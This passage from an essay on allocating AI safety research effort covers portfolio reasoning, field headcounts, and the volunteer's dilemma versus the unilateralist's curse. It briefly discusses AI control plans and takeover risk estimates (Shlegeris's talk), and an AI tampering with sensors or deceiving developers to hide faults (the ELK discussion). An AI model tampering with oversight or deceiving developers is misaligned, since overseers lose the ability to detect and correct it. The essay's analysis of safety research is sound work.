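
They therefore also want the company to use AI to make Plans A and B more likely. AI could help invent ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, or demonstrate dangers that persuade governments to act. The plan starts with very little time, and this work could buy more.

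The expected value of each kind of work depends on how likely each scenario is. The table gives another invented example, showing how much good one more researcher would do in each case.

| Scenario | Probability | Theory | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decade of slow development | 10% | 10 | 4 |
| A pause of a few months | 40% | 1 | 3 |
| No slowdown | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 1.4 | 2.1 |

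The next researcher should do experiments here. If the chance of a slow decade rose above about 19 per cent, with the other two scenarios keeping the same ratio to each other, she should do theory instead. Dividing people in proportion to the probabilities would be a mistake, because half of the probability is on no slowdown, and one person can do very little in that case.

People can also plan for uncertainty about things other than time. *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* (Cotton-Barratt, 2017) lists how suddenly AI might improve, how many groups will develop it, and whether they will be in companies, governments or universities. In the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, Cotton-Barratt says that researchers have more influence over near-term scenarios because they can better judge what they will look like. Work aimed at the distant future might turn out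 to be completely confused. This favours experiments on existing models, though it also supports Kosoy's decision to keep her theory general.

### When a portfolio is just an excuse

People can defend almost any project by saying that the field should try many things, but the illustration with 100 researchers offers a way to test that defence. Suppose that 70 of them do experiments, 30 do theory, and somebody proposes a new approach with a 2 per cent ceiling. Like the others, it would need 20 people to get halfway to its ceiling. Moving one experimenter to it would add about 0.04 percentage points to the field's chance of success and subtract about 0.12 through the lost experimental work. The new approach would need a ceiling of about 6 per cent to justify moving even one person.

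Nobody can check such small estimates, and whoever proposed the project will probably say 6 per cent. It is easier to check whether they can explain how and when the project would help. For example, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* argues that even a "squishy, gameable standard" for AI safety could be useful. A company that released a model without showing that it was safe would face bad publicity and unhappy employees, so it might invest more in alignment. Somebody who disagrees can look at whether companies with such standards do invest more in alignment or use the standards to make unsafe models look safe.

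A theorist who defends her work as part of the field's portfolio should be able to say in which scenario it would be ready in time, who would use it, and what would make her give it up. Saying that somebody should work on theory isn't enough, since people already do. If nothing would make her give it up, she is no longer using portfolio reasoning.

Some stubbornness can still be good for a field. By the 1790s, only a few chemists still defended the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher accepts that Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to hold on to it for so long, but thinks it was good for chemistry that Priestley and a few others gave the theory every chance to succeed. His argument would have been much weaker if half of Europe's chemists had joined them.

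## The worry that nobody has the key problems covered

People already work on theory and most other parts of AI safety, but several people who have looked closely at the field think hardly anyone is working on its hardest problems. In 2023 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner said he used to assume that plenty of people were working on alignment. When he looked more closely, he found about 300 alignment researchers and no hidden elite team that would step in later. Machine learning had perhaps 100,000 people, and a single conference could attract 30,000. OpenAI had about 400 employees, of whom roughly seven were on the team trying to align systems more capable than people.

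The state of the research worried Aschenbrenner more than the number of researchers. RLHF and similar methods work only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and he thought hardly anyone had a plan for when they no longer can. The AI companies' best idea was to improve their methods as they went along and use each generation of AI to help supervise the next. He thought this might work, but found it embarrassing that nobody had a better plan.

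Soares examined whether the field's plans address what he considers the hard part. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly start to carry over to almost everything, while its good behaviour won't. Evolution, for example, shaped humans to reproduce, but once they were clever enough they invented birth control. One plan, "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), would train a second system to report information held by the first, so that developers notice when the first starts to consider deceiving them. Soares objects that the first system may invent concepts the second can't interpret, and that if the second is capable enough to interpret them, developers have two dangerous systems to align.

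Soares liked John Wentworth's research better, though he doubted it would succeed. Wentworth hoped to show that objective facts determine which concepts are useful, so that people could recognise those concepts even in an alien mind. But Soares said Wentworth was mostly working on something else by then. Soares also warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of the people he discussed and would be especially brief about Kosoy, so his survey is poor evidence for or against her agenda.

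Wentworth thinks most of the field studies easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He mostly takes this for granted and tries to explain how the field got this way, and he apologises to the researchers he is being rude about.

These critics don't agree about what is missing. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is a machine-learning problem. He was very sceptical of ARC's mathematics and MIRI's decision theory, and wanted the best machine-learning researchers to run a programme on the scale of the moon landing, so his argument doesn't help a mathematician justify doing theory. Wentworth wants to recruit people with the skills of a physicist, and found the people he had in mind at a theory conference. He might be just as worried even if Aschenbrenner got everything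 he asked for.

### Four ways for a problem to be uncovered

A problem is covered if enough capable people are working on it with a plan that could succeed. "Nobody has it covered" can therefore mean four different things, and each calls for a different response.

| What is wrong | What might fix it | Can a head count show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is assigned | One person takes it on | Yes, if the count is detailed enough |
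| Too few people | More recruits and more posts | Only if someone knows how many are needed |
| The wrong people | Different recruits, or years of training | No |
| No plan that could work | A new idea, or more time to find one | No |

People often confuse these meanings. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda and no named successor to Superalignment, its former team for aligning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI still had several teams doing related work, including one called Alignment, so the complaint is about whether those teams had a plan, rather than whether anyone was assigned.

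Aschenbrenner hoped that enough talented recruits would produce a plan. He thought the lack of progress so far was almost no evidence that alignment is too hard, because the same effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4. One commenter replied that no plan can align AI with humanity, because people's interests conflict, and that the appearance of progress only encourages companies to carry on. Another answered that an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable result. That goal is closer to what most alignment researchers are trying to achieve, and conflict between people doesn't make it impossible.

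### What the head counts show

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working full time on technical AI safety grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and the number doing other AI safety work full time grew from about 100 to about 500. The table groups the organisations listed in the analysis by their main activity.

| Main activity | Full-time staff |
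|---|---|
| Agent foundations and ARC's theory | 12 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 100 |
| Interpretability (how networks work inside) | 122 |
| Other technical work, mostly experimental | about 370 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting and watching AI companies | 26 |

By this count, theorists make up 2 per cent of technical staff, which fits Kosoy's claim that theory lags behind. But the figures are rough. The person who compiled them looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. The count classes all 40 people listed at Anthropic as interpretability researchers. It lists five advocates at MIRI, which is hard to believe of an organisation that spent $7.1 million that year. A commenter noticed that the new edition had also raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested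 that the true current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

The number of theorists also depends on who counts as one. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 100 people work on AI whose outputs come with mathematical guarantees, and that 10 to 50 study how structure develops in a network during training, a field that includes singular learning theory. Adding both groups to the 12 gives about 30 to 160 people, though many of them run experiments.

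A dispute in June 2026 shows that the number of people working directly on aligning superintelligent systems depends on what counts as direct work. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA*, said that almost nobody in AI safety does it. They could name ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. One commenter on *PSA* thought the number was a few hundred, counting people who study honesty, interpretability and how training generalises. The two sides could agree on where everyone works and still disagree about the total, because they differ over whether research on today's models helps to align much stronger ones. The total will be small for someone who expects an abrupt change, as Soares does, and large for someone who expects gradual progress.

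An American advocate counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He used public websites and LinkedIn, sorted people by job title, and split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations do. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers and most professors. He also left out the ten people at his own advocacy group, which expected to run out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1. He didn't publish the list of names, so others can't easily check his judgements.

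He thinks the ratio should be the other way round, because policy research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, just as a surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders but hardly any use to one. This argument is persuasive for papers that discuss policy in general terms, but less so for work on what a bill should require companies to test, since advocates need a good bill to argue for. A mathematician who moves into policy to write general papers would join the part of the field that already has the most people.

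A headcount can show that nobody is working on a problem, but not how many people would be enough. One commenter on the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* offered comparisons using figures from ChatGPT, including about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and one, Newton, for the law of gravitation. Twelve people might be plenty for theory if it is like gravitation, but even 160 is far too few if it is more like the genome project.

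Growth rates are a little more informative. Technical AI safety grew by about 21 per cent a year, and another commenter estimated that capabilities research grew by 30 to 40 per cent. If both rates continued for five years, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would be 1.4 to 2.1 times as high. But company decisions can change these numbers suddenly. When Anthropic moved dozens of engineers out of capabilities research in November 2026, it may have moved about as many people as the 2025 count included from Anthropic in total.

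The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 24 research programmes that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and six that address the tendency of an AI with a goal to resist correction. But a programme might have one member or a hundred, and even 24 programmes may not include a plan that works.

### Why a gap lasts when everyone can see it

Plenty of people want to do this work. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project and announced 60 grantees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the MATS fellowship rose about twentyfold in three years. Some of the gaps must therefore persist for reasons other than a shortage of applicants.

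Everyone may be waiting for someone else to act. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma, in which n people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and whoever acts loses c. A person who acts is sure to get b − c, while one who waits gets b unless all the others wait too.

Suppose each person waits with probability q. Nobody has a reason to change her mind when acting and waiting are equally good, which means that

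b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q^(n−1) = c/b.

The chance that all n people wait is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the burden of acting is a tenth of the benefit to each person, two people will both wait only 1 per cent of the time. With ten people, each waits 77 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to about 8 per cent. With 300 people, each waits more than 99 per cent of the time, and that chance is almost 10 per cent. Making the gap more widely known can therefore slightly reduce the chance that anyone fills it.

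Theory resembles this game in some ways, since anyone can use a theorem once it is public, but the person who proves it may have given up years of other work. In Diekmann's game, though, a volunteer always succeeds. If she had only a 5 per cent chance, her expected gain from acting would be at most 0.05b. She would give up 0.1b to act, so she wouldn't do it even if nobody else could. An apparent failure to coordinate may just be many people reaching the same unfavourable view of theory. An altruist would include everyone else's gain in b, and might act at much worse odds.

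If people are waiting for each other to act, a funder can help by lowering the cost of acting. In the example with ten people, halving the cost cuts the chance that nobody acts from about 8 per cent to under 4. Asking and paying a particular person to do the job would be better still.

Wentworth has a different explanation, in which people do volunteer but don't stay. He imagines two new researchers who each spend a few months on a problem. One picks ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy research. The other picks something easier, produces some small results, and continues. Funders can see his results but can't easily tell whether they make anyone safer.

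This process can leave few people working on hard problems even if as many start on them as on easy ones. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 70 per cent of those on hard problems leave, compared with 20 per cent of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 51 on the easy ones. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones.

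He also thinks many researchers flinch away from the hardest problems. For example, a researcher studying ELK might notice that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nothing they observe would reveal the fault. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that partial progress is useful or that future AI will solve the rest. This may well happen, but it is hard to test because a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would say the same things.

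Fashion can also leave problems neglected. Many AI safety researchers train on the same programmes, get money from the same few funders and live in the same two or three cities. Transformer argues that this makes research cluster around a few ideas. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, for example, attributes the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, some of the 122 people in the table are there because funders liked the subject, and a twentyfold rise in applications may bring more people to the same research areas.

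### When it takes only one person to do harm

The unilateralist's curse is the opposite problem, in which someone acts when everyone should have waited. The table compares the two. As before, the burden of volunteering is a tenth of the benefit, and each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging the harmful step.

| People who could act | Chance that nobody does the useful work | Chance that somebody takes the harmful step |
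|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 10 | 8% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | more than 99.9% |

Theory mostly fits the volunteer's dilemma, because a theorist who fails rarely harms anyone else. The main exception is alignment research that makes AI more capable. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, gives an example from experimental work. Some OpenAI researchers joined WebGPT, a project that let a model search the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. WebGPT led directly to ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

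ChatGPT also used RLHF, which Christiano and others had developed as alignment research. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. The essay argues that RLHF made more difference than that, because people had preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a model more than 100 times larger trained without it. Kosoy's regret bounds are much further from a product than either project was, so a theorist has less reason to worry about this.

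Efforts to slow AI down can have either problem. Working out how to verify a treaty harms nobody, but it may never happen because everyone assumes someone else is doing it. A publicity stunt or an exaggerated claim to a senator risks the unilateralist's curse. A campaigner can therefore start on verification without asking anyone, but she should talk to other campaigners before a stunt.

The unilateralist's curse is also one of the better arguments for a slowdown. If ten companies could each release a dangerous system, the company that worries least decides for everyone, and a binding agreement would take that decision away from it. *What just happened?* suggests that people at OpenAI justified launching ChatGPT by saying that someone else would do it if they didn't. The rivals most likely to do so were other researchers who cared about alignment and were making the same argument. Expecting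 someone else to act leads people to leave useful work undone in the volunteer's dilemma, but here it led researchers to do something risky.

### When it is someone else's job

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk about what an AI company should do if it is about to build extremely powerful AI and believes that a rival will cause a catastrophe if it waits. Under his plan, the company would use its models to help people check other models' work, and would test the models in situations where they seem to have a real chance to seize power. When Shlegeris published the talk, he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover if companies deployed such AI within ten years using a plan like this.

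By then he regretted sounding so relaxed, because he considered that risk plainly unacceptable. He said he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. Reducing the chance of such a bad situation was "someone else's job", so he often didn't think about how bad it was.

Dividing the work like this makes sense. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a company ends up in such an emergency, and a 15 per cent chance of a takeover if it does. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 per cent. Halving either number reduces it to 6 per cent, so Shlegeris can work on the second while somebody else works on the first. He would probably be less useful if he tried to do both.

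But somebody has to be doing the other job, and in this case people were. Shlegeris realised his mistake mainly through conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was developing safety standards that his plan would probably have failed. Without those conversations he might have kept treating a 10 to 20 per cent risk as fairly low. He came to think that the field should perhaps aim for a risk of about 1 per cent, partly by getting companies to slow down near the end and partly through better arguments for safety, including theoretical ones like those ARC is looking for.

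The two jobs can also interfere with each other. If a good emergency plan makes companies less careful about avoiding the emergency, the chance of an emergency might rise from 80 to 100 per cent. Halving the risk of a takeover in an emergency would then leave an overall risk of 7.5 per cent instead of 6.

Theorists divide the work in a similar way when they leave it to others to get companies to use their results. That is reasonable if a theorist can name someone who is trying to do this and she talks to them now and then. If she can't, she has found another problem that nobody is assigned to, and her own work depends on someone solving it.

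### Whether a gap is a reason to fill it

Before joining theory because it has too few people, our mathematician should ask why it has so few. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all important problems are solvable, and that people neglect 20 per cent of the solvable ones and 90 per cent of the hopeless ones. A neglected problem then has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 18 per cent chance of being solvable. If she would achieve ten times as much on a solvable one as in her next-best job, and nothing on a hopeless one, her expected output is 1.8 times as high, so she should take on the neglected problem even though it is probably hopeless. If she would achieve only five times as much, her expected output is 0.9 times as high, and she should take the other job.

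If the trouble is that the wrong people are working on the problem, she has a reason to join only if she is the right sort of person. Wentworth thinks that progress on the core problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and that doctorates in almost every other technical field don't provide it. He bases this impression on people he has met, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. She could spend a few weeks on the problem of tampered sensors and look for somewhere to start. Finding a starting point would be good evidence that she is suited to the work, while finding none in so short a trial would be much weaker evidence that she isn't.

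If nobody has a plan that could work, another researcher without a plan doesn't help much. She would have to look for one herself, and should expect to spend a long time with nothing to show a funder. Wentworth expects people in that position to drop out, so she would need savings or an unusually patient funder.

She also can't fill every gap. One more person would increase the number of theorists in the 2025 count by 8 per cent, or the number of US advocates in the other count by about 2 per cent. Those percentages alone don't tell her which to choose. People who feel responsible for every uncovered problem may keep moving to whichever one seems most neglected and never stay long enough to be useful.

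If she takes on a neglected problem, she should tell other people, and tell them if she later gives it up. Otherwise someone who notices the problem may leave it alone for years because they think she is still working on it.
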